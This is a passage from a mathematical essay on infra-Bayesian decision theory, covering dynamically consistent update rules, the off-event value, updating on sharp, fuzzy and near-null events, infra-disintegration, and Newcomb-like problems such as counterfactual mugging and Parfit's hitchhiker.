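Updating in one step or several gives the same result, provided that g stays the same. Updating on L and then on L′ replaces f by g outside L′ and then outside L, so the result equals f where both events occur and g elsewhere, just as it does after a single update on their intersection. The raw update is also linear, so it maps straight lines between a-measures to straight lines and creates no new corners. The implementation by Aryal and colleagues therefore only has to store and update the corners of the set.

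The rule takes the plan for the other branches as given. If the agent intended to play safe after tails, b would be 0.25 under both members. After heads, playing safe would then guarantee 0.5 and taking the risk only 0.35, so the agent would play safe. Each half of this plan is optimal given the other half, but the whole plan guarantees only 0.5, when 0.6 was available. Dynamic consistency keeps an agent on the best plan if it has found it, but to find it the agent must compare entire plans.

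### When the off-event value cancels

For a single probability distribution P, the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The numerator of the rule becomes P(Lf) + P((1 − L)g) − P((1 − L)g), and the denominator simplifies in the same way, so

h(f | L, g) = P(Lf) / P(L),

where P(Lf) is the expected value of f counted only on L. This is Bayes' rule, and g has disappeared. If P(L) = 0, it is still 0/0. The infra-Bayesian rule therefore has nothing to add when an agent with a single distribution conditions on a null event.

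With several members, g generally does not cancel, because the worst member for the whole function need not be the worst for either part. In the game, B is the worst member for the risk after heads, and A is the worst for the risk after tails. The two separate minima sum to 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, but the minimum of the sums is 0.6.

The denominator of the rule measures how much the agent's guarantee depends on what happens in L. Appel and Kosoy define it as the probability of L relative to g, but they also describe it as the value at stake in L, and "stake" is the more accurate name. For a single distribution, the stake is P(L). For a credal set and a constant g = c, it works out as

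(1 − c) × lower probability of L + c × upper probability of L.

For any g between 0 and 1, the stake lies between the lower and upper probabilities. Normalisation can therefore fail only if some members give L probability zero or arbitrarily small probabilities. This is the usual situation for an agent with infinite histories, as we saw with the hypothesis "every other bit is 0".

The two extreme constants treat such members very differently. With g = 0, the updated value is the smallest P(Lf) divided by the smallest P(L), so members that predicted L badly tend to determine the answer. Under the hypothesis "every other bit is 0", the update fails after a first bit of 1. With g = 1, a member whose P(L) is a fraction r of the upper probability values f at

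1 − r × (1 − E_P[f | L]).

The worse the member predicted L, the closer this value is to 1, and the less likely the member is to be the worst. A member with r = 0 always gives 1, so it never matters. For a first bit of 1, the update rule gives the same answer as regular extension.

### A member that ruled the observation out

The agent's actual g usually lies between these extremes, and a member that gave L probability zero can then still affect the updated values. Suppose a credal set has two members:

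- Member one gives L probability 1/2. When L does not happen, the agent gets 0.4 on average, so this branch contributes 0.2.
- Member two gives L probability 0, and the agent gets v on average.

Let x be the expected payoff on L under member one, which depends on what the agent does there. The raw update turns member one into a pair worth x/2 + 0.2. Member two becomes (0, v), whose measure is zero, so it is worth v whatever the agent does. The raw value of a continuation is the smaller of x/2 + 0.2 and v.

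| v | Raw value of 0 | Raw value of 1 | Updated value | For x = 0.4 | For x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | undefined | – | – |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | smaller of 5x and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | smaller of 5x/3 and 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | x | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | x | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If v is at least 0.7, member two is never worse than member one, since x/2 + 0.2 is at most 0.7. Member two then has no effect, and the agent uses member one's conditional expectation.

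If v is between 0.2 and 0.7, member two caps the value. At v = 0.5, the value reaches this cap at x = 0.6, so the updated agent is indifferent between a continuation worth 0.6 and one worth 0.9. This follows from dynamic consistency, since both continuations guaranteed exactly 0.5 in advance. But L has now happened, and 0.9 is better under the only member that allowed it. The agent could use regular extension to break the tie. In this example, doing so doesn't lower the guarantee, which is 0.5 either way.

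If v is at most 0.2, member two is the worst case for every continuation, so the stake is zero. The update then fails, even though member one assigns L probability 1/2 and implies a definite choice about what to do next. The update also fails for every v if we set g = 0, because member two then becomes (0, 0).

The rule does remove one oddity of regular extension. In the earlier example with seeds, the lowest probability of seeds jumped from member B's 0.1 to member A's 0.9 once δ, the probability that B gave the observation, reached 0. Now suppose A gives the observation probability 1/2 and has a b of 0.2 afterwards, and the agent gets 0.8 on average under B if the observation does not happen. If a seed is worth 1, the updated value is 0.9 for every δ below 0.2, including δ = 0, because the agent does too well under B when the observation does not happen for B to be the worst case.

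If the agent instead gets only 0.1 under B when the observation does not occur, the updated value is 0.1 for every small positive δ, but the update fails at δ = 0. So B can still dominate after predicting the observation very badly, but only if the agent would have done badly under B without the observation.

### When nothing is at stake

Appel and Kosoy show that normalisation fails exactly when the raw update has a single minimal a-measure, of the form (0, b). An a-measure in the set is *minimal* if it can't be formed by adding to another member a nonzero amount that never lowers a value. Only the minimal a-measures are needed to find the worst case. At v = 0.1, the single minimal a-measure is (0, 0.1), since the pair for member one has a higher value for every f. Appel compares this failure to conditioning an ordinary distribution on an event of probability zero, which also leaves a measure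 of total mass 0. In both cases, the agent's guarantee is the same whatever it does next.

An agent that has several hypotheses, each with its own infradistribution, can often avoid the failure. Let hypothesis i have prior probability ζᵢ, functional hᵢ and stake sᵢ in L. The value of f under the prior is the average Σ ζᵢ hᵢ(f). Applying the update rule to this average gives

h(f | L, g) = Σ ζᵢ sᵢ hᵢ(f | L, g) / Σ ζᵢ sᵢ.

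The agent updates each hypothesis separately and multiplies its prior probability by its stake, whereas Bayes' rule would multiply by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis. If every hypothesis is a single distribution, the stake equals that probability and the update is Bayes' rule. Appel and Kosoy call the general result the InfraBayes theorem.

Suppose the first hypothesis is the set above with v = 0.5, which has a stake of 0.3, and the second is a single distribution that gives L probability 0.6. If they start with equal probability, their weights after L are 1/3 and 2/3. With v = 0.1, the first hypothesis has a stake of zero, so the second gets all the weight. The combined update still works, although the first hypothesis could not have been updated by itself. It fails only when every hypothesis with positive prior probability has a stake of zero.

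A hypothesis can therefore lose its weight in two ways. Every member may give the observation probability zero, as in Bayes' rule, or one member may be so bad that nothing the agent does after L can improve the guarantee. The second hypothesis about the bird's levers, under which everything is destroyed whatever the bird does, loses its weight through such a member. Once the stake in L is zero, it stays zero for every later observation, because h gives every continuation the same value.

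The result of an update therefore depends on whether two possibilities are members of one set or separate hypotheses in a prior. If member two with v = 0.1 were a separate hypothesis, it would have a stake of zero and drop out after L, even if its prior probability were 0.99. The agent would then use member one's conditional expectation, x. If both are members of the same set, the agent gets no guidance after L. The update rule doesn't determine which uncertainties should be given probabilities.

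### Gilboa and Schmeidler's version

When Appel and Kosoy introduced a-measures in 2020, they believed that the dynamically consistent update rule was new. Kosoy has since said that the correct rule was already in a 1993 paper by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. Their version describes beliefs through the agent's preferences between acts, which assign a prize to every possible outcome, and uses no a-measures or functionals. To compare two acts after L, the agent replaces both with the same fixed act outside L, then compares the results using its original preferences. The fixed act plays the role of g, and Kosoy regards the two formulations as equivalent.

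Gilboa and Schmeidler restricted the fixed act more than infra-Bayesianism does. They worked with Choquet expected utility, which represents beliefs by a function on events that need not be additive. According to Wang (2003), they showed that the updated preferences fit the same theory only if the fixed act yields either the highest or the lowest possible payoff, which means g must be 1 or 0 in our notation. Infradistributions form a larger class, and updating one gives another for any suitable g, provided that normalisation succeeds. The agent can therefore use the utility it expects in the other branches as g.

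The case g = 1 was already known in statistics. If f is 1 on some event and 0 elsewhere, the formula becomes the Dempster–Shafer rule. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* credits Gilboa and Schmeidler with axiomatising this rule. The rule is pessimistic because it compares every payoff on L with the best that could have happened elsewhere.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also defined a maximum-likelihood rule for sets of distributions, which keeps only the members that gave L the highest probability and updates those by Bayes' rule. It agrees with the g = 1 rule for agents that both theories can describe, but not for every credal set. Suppose one member gives L probability 0.5 and values a continuation at 0.6, while another gives L probability 0.45 and values it at 0. Maximum likelihood drops the second member and returns 0.6. With g = 1, the second member gives 1 − (0.45/0.5) × (1 − 0) = 0.1,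 which is the updated value because it is lower than 0.6.

Kosoy's remark about the correct rule cannot refer to maximum likelihood, which can violate dynamic consistency. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) studies a family of rules that includes both maximum likelihood and updating every member of the agent's set. Under each rule, the agent keeps the members that seem plausible enough after the observation and applies Bayes' rule to them. The paper defends the resulting preference reversals as something the agent must accept to learn which members to trust. Infra-Bayesian updating also takes account of how well each member predicted the observation, but it avoids reversals by dropping the paper's assumption of *consequentialism*, which says that after L only payoffs on L matter.

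Kosoy now thinks the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism is that it combines sets of probabilities with reinforcement learning theory. She doubts that this strictly required a good update rule, and thinks good learning algorithms matter more in practice.

### Beliefs that depend on utility

Because g comes from the agent's utility function, two agents with the same credal set and the same observation can end up with different infradistributions if their utility functions differ. A Bayesian with one prior updates the same way whatever its utility function. One could reasonably object that the infra-Bayesian rule mixes up what is likely with what is good.

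The example with the null member makes this objection quite strong. Let v = 0.5, and suppose that, according to member one, it rains with probability 0.6 after L. The updated value of a function that is 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise is 5/3 × 0.6 = 1. The updated value of the function that is 1 if it stays dry and 0 otherwise is 5/3 × 0.4, or about 0.67. These values sum to more than 1, so they cannot be lower probabilities from a credal set. Even a constant payoff of 0.5 has an updated value of 5/6, because normalisation fixes only the values of the constants 0 and 1.

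The updated set can't be read as a set of forecasts, because it contains one measure with total mass 5/3 and b = 0, and one with total mass 0 and b = 1, and neither is a probability distribution. Kosoy notes that updating a credal set generally produces an infradistribution that is not a credal set. A reader of the introduction to infra-Bayesianism asked her whether some aspect of reality should determine which a-measures the agent uses. She answered that a credal set is a claim that the true distribution lies in the set, and that if the claim is true, there is a lower bound on expected utility. A more general infradistribution is like a property that a distribution can have to a greater or lesser degree, and the bound it gives varies with the true distribution.

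It seems better to treat the updated values as a summary for making decisions, because this explanation of their purpose does not make them degrees of belief. An agent can still make forecasts by regular extension if it keeps its record of observations and the original credal set, which need not depend on utility. In the example, it would forecast rain with probability 0.6.

An agent with a credal set can avoid the dependence on utility by updating every member of the set, but it then gives up dynamic consistency. The infra-Bayesian rule gives up consequentialism instead. *Inertial Updating* (2023) shows that, for an agent that maximises expected utility, consequentialism, dynamic consistency and a further coherence condition lead to Bayes' rule after every non-null event. Wang cites a stronger theorem by Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton, which shows that the update must still be Bayesian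 if the agent keeps dynamic consistency and all of Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice except the sure-thing principle. (The sure-thing principle says that the ranking of two acts doesn't depend on their outcomes in states where those outcomes are the same.) An agent with a credal set therefore can't satisfy all of these conditions.

The remaining option is to allow only rectangular sets, for which updating every member is already consistent. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) treats dynamic consistency as fundamental to rationality and shows how to revise an agent's comparisons to obtain a rectangular set. The agent's updated beliefs would then no longer depend on its utility, but the agent could lose information, as it did with COPY and REVERSE HEADS. In the game with the risky choice, the best guarantee would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

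Dynamic consistency does not determine how to update on observations to which every member gives probability zero. *Inertial Updating* calls the axiom's failure to constrain beliefs after null events a major drawback of the standard model. The paper strengthens the axiom to cover every event an agent might condition on. This leads to Roger Myerson's conditional probability systems, which are closely related to the Popper and Rényi axioms. The infra-Bayesian rule has no such extension built in. If every member gives L probability zero, the raw update consists only of pairs of the form (0, b), whatever g is.

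The dependence on utility also makes it harder to change the agent's goal. After heads in the game, the agent has stored 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B. These are totals under one utility function, and the agent cannot work out from them what the tails branch would be worth under another. If someone gives the agent a new goal after the coin toss, it has to go back to the original credal set and calculate both numbers again.

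## Which events an infradistribution can be updated on

To update on an event with indicator function L, the infra-Bayesian rule evaluates Lf + (1 − L)g, which equals f on the event and g elsewhere. The rule works for cylinder events but not for most others, because Appel and Kosoy define infradistributions only on continuous functions, and the combined function usually jumps at the event's boundary.

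### Sharp events

A function on infinite histories is continuous if its values at two histories are close whenever the histories agree for long enough. Discounted utility is continuous. With a discount factor of 0.9 and utility scaled between 0 and 1, two histories that agree for 50 steps differ in utility by at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005.

A function that is 1 on an event and 0 elsewhere is continuous only if the event is *clopen*, meaning both open and closed. An event is open if every history in it has a finite beginning that guarantees the event. It is closed if every history outside it has a finite beginning that rules the event out. With finitely many actions and observations, the clopen events are exactly those that some fixed number of steps always decides. (The space of infinite histories is then compact, so a single number of steps works for all histories.)

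Every cylinder event is therefore clopen. An infinite history is closed but generally not open, because no finite beginning guarantees the rest. "The store never runs out" is also closed but not open, and "the fraction of heads tends to one half" is neither closed nor open.

We earlier approximated "the store never runs out" in two ways, and only one uses clopen events. Whether the store survives to day n is known by day n. Whether it reaches N seeds before running out may stay undecided for any number of days, since the store can go back and forth between one seed and two. We can therefore update an infradistribution on the survival events, which gave a probability of 3/4 for a gain at two seeds, but not on the height events, which gave 7/9.

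### Why not allow every measurable function?

Suppose a credal set contains, for every n, the distribution Pₙ that puts all its probability on n heads followed by tails forever. For any continuous f, Pₙ(f) tends to the value of f at the all-heads sequence. Since the set is closed, it also contains the distribution that puts all its probability on that sequence.

Suppose we learn that tails comes up eventually, an event that is open but not closed. Regular extension drops the all-heads distribution and keeps every Pₙ. But for every continuous payoff f, the values Pₙ(f) still come arbitrarily close to the value of f at all heads, so the guarantee stays the same. Closing the set of distributions again brings back the all-heads distribution, although we have just learned that it is wrong.

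We could distinguish the two cases by evaluating all bounded measurable functions. But the linear functionals on this larger class correspond to measures that may be only finitely additive. The distributions Pₙ would then accumulate at measures that give probability 0 to every sequence named so far, including all heads, and probability 1 to tails eventually coming up. Appel thinks such a theory is probably possible, but expects subtle problems throughout, because most of measure theory assumes countable additivity.

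Using continuous functions also makes it easier for a hypothesis to be approximately right. Two distributions count as close if they agree about a long initial stretch, even if they disagree completely about the distant future. In this sense, the agent with a uniform prior over a coin's bias approaches the truth, although its distance from the truth over the whole future stays at 1.

### Fuzzy events

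Sharp events are even more limited when outcomes vary continuously. If an outcome is a temperature between 20 and 21 degrees, the only clopen events are the whole range and the empty set.

Appel and Kosoy therefore let L be any continuous function with values between 0 and 1. L(x) is the probability that outcome x would produce the observation. For a noisy thermometer, it could be the probability that the display shows 20.5 when the true temperature is x.

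We can derive this version from the sharp one by adding a coordinate that records whether the observation occurred. An a-measure (m, b) then divides its mass at x between "yes" and "no" in the proportions L(x) and 1 − L(x). "Yes" is a clopen event, and updating on it gives

(m, b) → (L·m, b + m((1 − L)g)),

where L·m is the measure m reweighted by L. The normalised formula is the same as before, with the function L in place of the event. Successive updates with the same g still combine into one, now on the product of the likelihoods, as in Bayes' rule.

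Aryal and colleagues take L to be the indicator function of the observed event, which is enough for an agent with finitely many possible observations. An agent with a continuous sensor also has to update on readings of probability zero.

### When the observation becomes very improbable

The probability that a continuous sensor's reading falls in a narrow interval of width c is roughly c times the density of the reading. We therefore replace L by cL, keep L and g fixed, and let c tend to 0. The update rule gives 0/0 at c = 0, but its limit may still exist.

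Let C be a compact credal set and h(f) the smallest P(f) over its members. The update on cL evaluates

g + cL(f − g),

which member P values at P(g) + c × P(L(f − g)). As a function of c, this is a straight line that starts at P(g). By Danskin's theorem, the minimum of these lines starts out with the smallest slope found among the lines that start lowest. Only the members with the smallest P(g) therefore matter in the limit. Call the set of these members C_g.

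Applying the theorem to each term of the update rule and dividing by c gives

h(f | cL, g) → [min P(L(f − g)) − min P(−Lg)] / [min P(L(1 − g)) − min P(−Lg)],

with every minimum over C_g, provided that the denominator is positive. This is also what we would get by updating C_g on L, since P(g) is the same for all its members and cancels. If C_g has just one member P, and P(L) > 0, the limit simplifies to

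P(Lf) / P(L),

which is P's ordinary Bayesian posterior.

For example, suppose a boiler is either faulty or sound, and the credal set contains every probability of a fault from 0.3 to 0.8. A thermometer's reading is spread evenly between 20 and 21 degrees if the boiler is sound, and between 20 and 22 if it is faulty. The agent learns that the reading lies in an interval of width c around 20.5, which has probability c for a sound boiler and c/2 for a faulty one. The off-event value g is 0.4 for a faulty boiler and 0.6 for a sound one, so the prior with a fault probability of 0.8 is the worst for g.

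| Width of interval | Updated value of 1 if faulty | Updated value of 1 if sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

When the interval is narrower than 2/9, the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian with a prior of 0.8, whose posterior probability of a fault is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. By contrast, regular extension, which *Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2009) treats as the standard way to update a set, gives fault probabilities ranging from 0.18 to 0.67, however narrow the interval is.

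The infra-Bayesian agent loses its uncertainty because its response to a very improbable reading hardly changes the expected utility of its whole plan. If the reading has probability at most 0.01, the response can change the plan's expected utility by at most 0.01 under any prior. The same prior therefore stays the worst whatever the response, unless two priors were nearly tied as the worst.

The result is therefore sensitive to g. If we swap the two off-event values, the worst prior is 0.3 and the probability of a fault tends to 0.18. If g is 0.5 in both cases, all the priors tie, so none drops out, and the two bets have updated values of 0.21 and 0.45 at every interval width. With off-event values of 0.499 and 0.501, the agent is again an ordinary Bayesian, but only for intervals narrower than about 0.0027 degrees.

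The best plan under the maximin rule often makes several members tie for worst, as in the game with the risky choice. If the agent revised its response to each narrow interval separately, every revision would assume the same worst prior, but together the revisions could change which prior is worst. This is another reason for the agent to compare whole plans.

If the single worst member assigns L an expectation of zero, the limit formula becomes 0/0. When the credal set has finitely many corners, the update already fails for every sufficiently small positive c, because the agent's guarantee no longer depends on what it does after the observation.

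Something similar can happen with long finite histories. Let ū be the upper probability of the observed history, and let g be the utility of the agent's original plan. A member can determine the updated values only if its expectation P(g) is within 2ū of the lowest among the members. If every member assigns the history a very low probability, few members may meet this condition. But for the hypothesis "every other bit is 0", each compatible history has probability 1 under some member, so ū stays at 1 and the condition excludes no members.

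The calculation with cL doesn't determine what to believe given a complete infinite history. It keeps L fixed, but as a history grows, its cylinder event changes shape as well as probability. The choice of L also matters when we approximate the event that the outcome has an exact value, for the same reason as in the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. With a noisy sensor, we don't have to choose L, because the density of the sensor's readings determines it.

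### Readings without bounds

Appel and Kosoy first developed the theory for compact spaces. This covers a sensor whose readings range from 20 to 21 degrees, but not one whose readings can be any real number. They later extended the theory to Polish spaces, which include the real line and the space of infinite sequences of real-valued observations.

The extension requires an infradistribution to have *compact almost-support*. This means that for every ε > 0, there is a compact set such that changing a payoff outside it by at most d changes the payoff's value by at most εd. A single probability distribution on the real line always meets this condition. For example, a standard normal variable is between −3 and 3 with probability 0.997, so the interval [−3, 3] works for ε = 0.003. The set of all distributions on the real line fails the condition because, for every bounded interval, the set includes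 a distribution that puts all its probability outside that interval. The agent therefore can't be completely ignorant about an unbounded quantity.

Polish spaces also let us discard outcomes with likelihood zero. The outcomes with L(x) > 0 form an open set, which may not be compact, so the original theory had to include its boundary. But an open subset of a Polish space is itself Polish, so the extended theory can leave the boundary out.

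Conditional values may have no limit as the likelihood tends to 0. Suppose outcomes lie in [0, 1], the likelihood is L(x) = x, and f(x) = sin(1/x) for x > 0. Near 0, f oscillates ever faster, but Lf tends to 0, so it extends continuously to x = 0 and the update rule can evaluate it. To make the space of outcomes with positive likelihood complete, Appel and Kosoy replace the distance between outcomes with one that includes |1/L(x) − 1/L(y)|, which puts outcomes of likelihood zero infinitely far away.

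The original correspondence between sets of a-measures and functionals on Polish spaces was subtly wrong because it used an unsuitable topology on the bounded continuous functions. Appel later found and corrected the error.

### Splitting a joint infradistribution

The classical theorem that Hirata formalised splits a joint distribution into a marginal and a kernel. The infra-Bayesian counterpart of a kernel is an *infrakernel* K, which assigns each x in X an infradistribution K(x) on Y, subject to continuity conditions.

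We can combine an infradistribution h on X with an infrakernel to obtain a joint one:

(h ⋉ K)(f) = h(x ↦ K(x)(f(x, ·))).

For each x, we apply K(x) to the payoff as a function of y. We then apply h to the results as a function of x. For ordinary probabilities, this gives the expected payoff when we draw x and then y.

An agent's beliefs about infinite histories can be built up one step at a time. *Proofs Theorem 1* shows that an infinite sequence of infrakernels combines into a single infrakernel under five conditions. One of them is that changing a payoff by at most d never changes its value by more than d. Without this condition, each step could magnify the change by a factor of 1.1, for example, and 50 steps could then magnify it more than 100 times.

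The reverse operation is not always possible. Suppose we toss a fair coin twice, and the second result either always matches the first or always differs from it. Let the credal set consist of these two distributions and their mixtures, and suppose that it splits into h and K. A bet that pays 1 for two heads is worth 0, because the results may always differ. Let a be the value that K(heads) assigns to heads on the second toss. Since h is concave and assigns heads on the first toss the value 1/2, the bet on two heads is worth at least a/2, so a = 0. The same argument with tails first shows that K(tails) also assigns 0 to heads on the second toss. The split would therefore make a bet on heads on the second toss worth 0, but this bet is worth 1/2 under every distribution in the set.

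Appel later constructed, for any credal set, the smallest set containing it that does split. In the example, this new set contains every joint distribution in which the first toss is fair, so the guaranteed probability of heads on the second toss falls from 1/2 to 0. Making a credal set rectangular loses information in the same way.

The construction takes the smallest closed set of pairs (x, distribution on Y) that contains (x, P(· | x)) for every member P and P-almost every x. The distributions paired with x then form K(x). Because the set is closed, it also contains the limits of conditional distributions at nearby values, which can determine K(x) when x has probability zero:

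- In the earlier example of a noisy reading, K(2) contains only N(1, 1/2), whichever version of the conditional distribution we start with.
- Suppose X is uniform on [0, 1], and Y is 0 if X is below 1/2 and 1 if it is above. At X = 1/2, both certainty that Y is 0 and certainty that Y is 1 are limits, so K(1/2) includes both. A regular conditional probability could give any answer there.
- For the bird that always presses lever 1, no other lever is close to lever 3. Nothing forces any distribution into K(lever 3), so the smallest set leaves it empty.

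The answer still depends on the choice of observation. For the store of seeds, the construction gives 3/4 and 7/9, the same two answers that requiring continuity gave.

### Updating an infradistribution that splits

Few useful properties of an infradistribution survive an update, but splitting does. Appel and Kosoy's infra-disintegration theorem says that if we update h ⋉ K on L(x, y) with off-event value g(x, y), the result is h′ ⋉ K′ for some h′ and K′. Let Lₓ and gₓ be L and g with x held fixed, and define

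α(x) = K(x)(Lₓ + (1 − Lₓ)gₓ) − K(x)((1 − Lₓ)gₓ),

β(x) = K(x)((1 − Lₓ)gₓ).

α(x) is the stake in the observation given x, and β(x) is the value that K(x) assigns to the other branches alone. Then K′(x) is K(x) updated on Lₓ with off-event value gₓ, and

h′(f) = [h(αf + β) − h(β)] / [h(α + β) − h(β)].

By the definition of K′(x), the value of the combined payoff Lₓfₓ + (1 − Lₓ)gₓ under K(x) is α(x) × K′(x)(fₓ) + β(x). Applying h to this function of x and normalising gives the formula.

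If α(x) = 0, K′(x) is undefined. In the classical theorem, we could set it to any distribution. Here we can do so if X is discrete, but otherwise the continuity conditions may prevent it. Even where α(x) is positive, K′(x) can become more and more sensitive to changes in the payoff as α(x) approaches 0, so K′ may not be an infrakernel.

The theorem gives a version of Bayes' rule for an agent that is unsure of its prior. Let x be the number i of a hypothesis with functional hᵢ, and let h be a credal set of priors ζ. If L and g don't depend on i directly, each hypothesis has a stake sᵢ and an off-event value βᵢ = hᵢ((1 − L)g). As *lbit proofs 6 propositions 39 47* states in different notation, the updated value of f is

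[min Σ ζᵢ(sᵢ hᵢ(f | L, g) + βᵢ) − min Σ ζᵢβᵢ] / [min Σ ζᵢ(sᵢ + βᵢ) − min Σ ζᵢβᵢ],

where each minimum is over the priors ζ. With a single prior, the βᵢ terms cancel and the formula becomes the InfraBayes theorem. With several, a different prior may be the worst in each term.

With this version of Bayes' rule, an agent can learn even when it knows nothing about the prior. Suppose the machine prints 1s with probability 1/3 or 2/3, and the prior probability of each bias can be anything from 0 to 1. After the machine prints three 0s, the agent bets on the fourth digit and receives 1 if it is right. If the agent updates every prior by Bayes' rule, it learns nothing, so either bet guarantees an expected payoff of only 1/3.

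Under the infra-Bayesian rule, the best bet after three 0s depends on the off-event value, which is what the agent's plan earns after all other records. The plan with the best guarantee is to bet on whichever digit came up more often in the first three, which has an expected payoff of 47/81 under either bias. Three 0s have probability 8/27 under bias 1/3 and 1/27 under bias 2/3, and the plan's payoffs after all other records contribute 31/81 under the first bias and 46/81 under the second. Betting on 0 after three 0s therefore guarantees 47/81 overall, while betting on 1 guarantees only 39/81.

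| Off-event value | Updated value of betting on 0 | Updated value of betting on 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 after every other record | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 after every other record | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Payoffs from the majority plan | 8/9 | 4/9 |

If the off-event value is 0, the agent bets on 1 after seeing three 0s, because the hypothesis that predicted those 0s poorly determines the worst case. If the off-event values are instead the payoffs from its actual plan, it bets on 0, as a Bayesian with equal prior probabilities would.

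## Counterfactual branches in Newcomb-like problems

In every example so far, what the agent would do on one branch had no effect on the other branches. A predictor can create such an effect. In a version of Newcomb's problem with smaller amounts than the original, an agent can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1. The opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A problem is *Newcomb-like* if the outcome depends on the agent's policy and not only on the actions it actually takes. In some of these problems, the predictor responds to what the agent would do on a branch that never occurs.

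### Counterfactual mugging

A perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The coin lands tails. Should the agent pay?

Before the coin toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. After tails, paying only loses $100. The agent can't promise in advance to pay, because Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* stipulates that the agent learns of the game only after the toss. The agent will also never meet Omega again. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory both imply refusing, while updateless decision theory, which evaluates whole policies without first updating on the observation,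 implies paying.

Let the utility be 0 for losing $100, 0.01 for no change and 1 for winning $10,000. Each policy has its own measure, and the raw update of the infra-Bayesian rule stores what that measure assigned to heads:

| Policy | Contribution of tails | Stored from heads | Raw value | Bayes' rule, given tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | ½ × 0 = 0 | ½ × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Refuse | ½ × 0.01 = 0.005 | ½ × 0.01 = 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

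Ordinary conditioning discards the stored amounts, which contain the only reason to pay.

The off-event value g cancels for a single distribution, as shown earlier, but it can matter here because each policy has its own distribution. Keeping g changes the choice only if the distribution on the other branch also depends on the policy. In an ordinary environment, the probability of an observation depends only on the history and the action before it, so what the agent would do after tails can't affect what it receives after heads. It would therefore store the same value for the heads branch whether it pays or refuses, and the ranking would be the same as under Bayes' rule.

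The agent must also avoid normalising each policy's measure separately. That would subtract 0.5 from the value of paying and 0.005 from the value of refusing, then double both, which again gives 0 for paying and 0.01 for refusing. Appel therefore prefers the raw update here, and allows rescaling only if it is the same for every policy. For example, subtracting 0.005 from both values and dividing by 0.5 gives 0.99 and 0.01.

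### The Nirvana device

Appel and Kosoy use the term *belief function* for a map that gives each policy its own set of a-measures over infinite histories. A belief function can describe any dependence on the policy, but planning or learning with one is hard. They therefore look for an equivalent description in which the environment responds only to actions.

One approach uses a separate environment for each prediction the predictor could make, with the prediction fixed in advance. If the agent acts against the prediction, the environment sends it to an imaginary state called *Nirvana*, which has maximal reward. The agent assigns no probabilities to these environments and ranks its policies by the worst case.

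Newcomb's problem has two environments, one for each prediction. If the predictor expected the agent to take one box, taking one box yields $10 and taking both leads to Nirvana. If the predictor expected it to take both, taking both yields $1 and taking one leads to Nirvana. The worst case is therefore $10 for taking one box and $1 for taking both.

If the predictor is perfect, the history "predicted to take one box, takes both" has probability zero under every policy. To evaluate it by conditioning, we would need a conditional probability that no limit or average determines. With the Nirvana device, we instead give the history a utility so high that it never determines the minimum. The agent doesn't have to believe it could reach Nirvana.

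In counterfactual mugging, the device works even if Nirvana is worth only 1, the same as winning the $10,000:

| Policy and time of evaluation | Omega predicted payment | Omega predicted refusal | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, before the toss | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 | ½ × 0.01 + ½ × 1 = 0.505 | 0.5 |
| Refuse, before the toss | ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Pay, both environments conditioned on tails | 0 | 1 | 0 |
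| Refuse, both environments conditioned on tails | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The worst cases before the toss equal the values from the belief function. But now neither environment depends on the policy, and the amount stored from heads is fixed within each environment, at 0.5 if Omega predicted payment and 0.005 if it predicted refusal. These amounts don't cancel, because they differ between the two environments. An agent that uses the infra-Bayesian update rule after tails still compares 0.5 with 0.01 and pays. An agent that instead updates each environment by Bayes' rule refuses.

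### Parfit's hitchhiker

The device can fail when a mistaken prediction keeps the agent out of the situation it was about. In a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is stranded in the desert, and a driver will take the traveller to the city only if the driver predicts the traveller will pay on arrival. Once in the city, the traveller no longer needs the driver and would rather keep the money.

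A reader asked how infra-Bayesianism handles this, and Appel replied with a version in which the driver's predictions are 99 per cent accurate. The utility is 0.5 for being alive and rich, 0.4 for being alive and poorer, and 0 for being dead. The belief function gives

- for paying, a probability of 0.99 of being alive and poorer and 0.01 of being dead, so the value is 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, and
- for refusing, a probability of 0.01 of being alive and rich and 0.99 of being dead, so the value is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

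These are also the raw values after the traveller arrives in the city. The traveller stores nothing from the other branch, since death has utility 0. The choice depends on the unnormalised mass, which is 0.99 for paying and 0.01 for refusing. If we normalised each policy's measure separately, we would compare 0.4 with 0.5, and the traveller would refuse.

The reader had assumed that the environment in which the driver predicted refusal becomes logically impossible on arrival and should therefore count as Nirvana. Appel answered that surviving is an ordinary observation, so the probability of death in that environment is converted into utility at death's actual value, 0. Only an action that contradicts the prediction leads to Nirvana.

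Now we fix the prediction in advance and let Nirvana be worth N:

| Policy | Driver predicted payment | Driver predicted refusal | Worst, N = 100 | Worst, N = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 | 0.01 × N | 0.396 | 0.01 |
| Refuse | 0.99 × N | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

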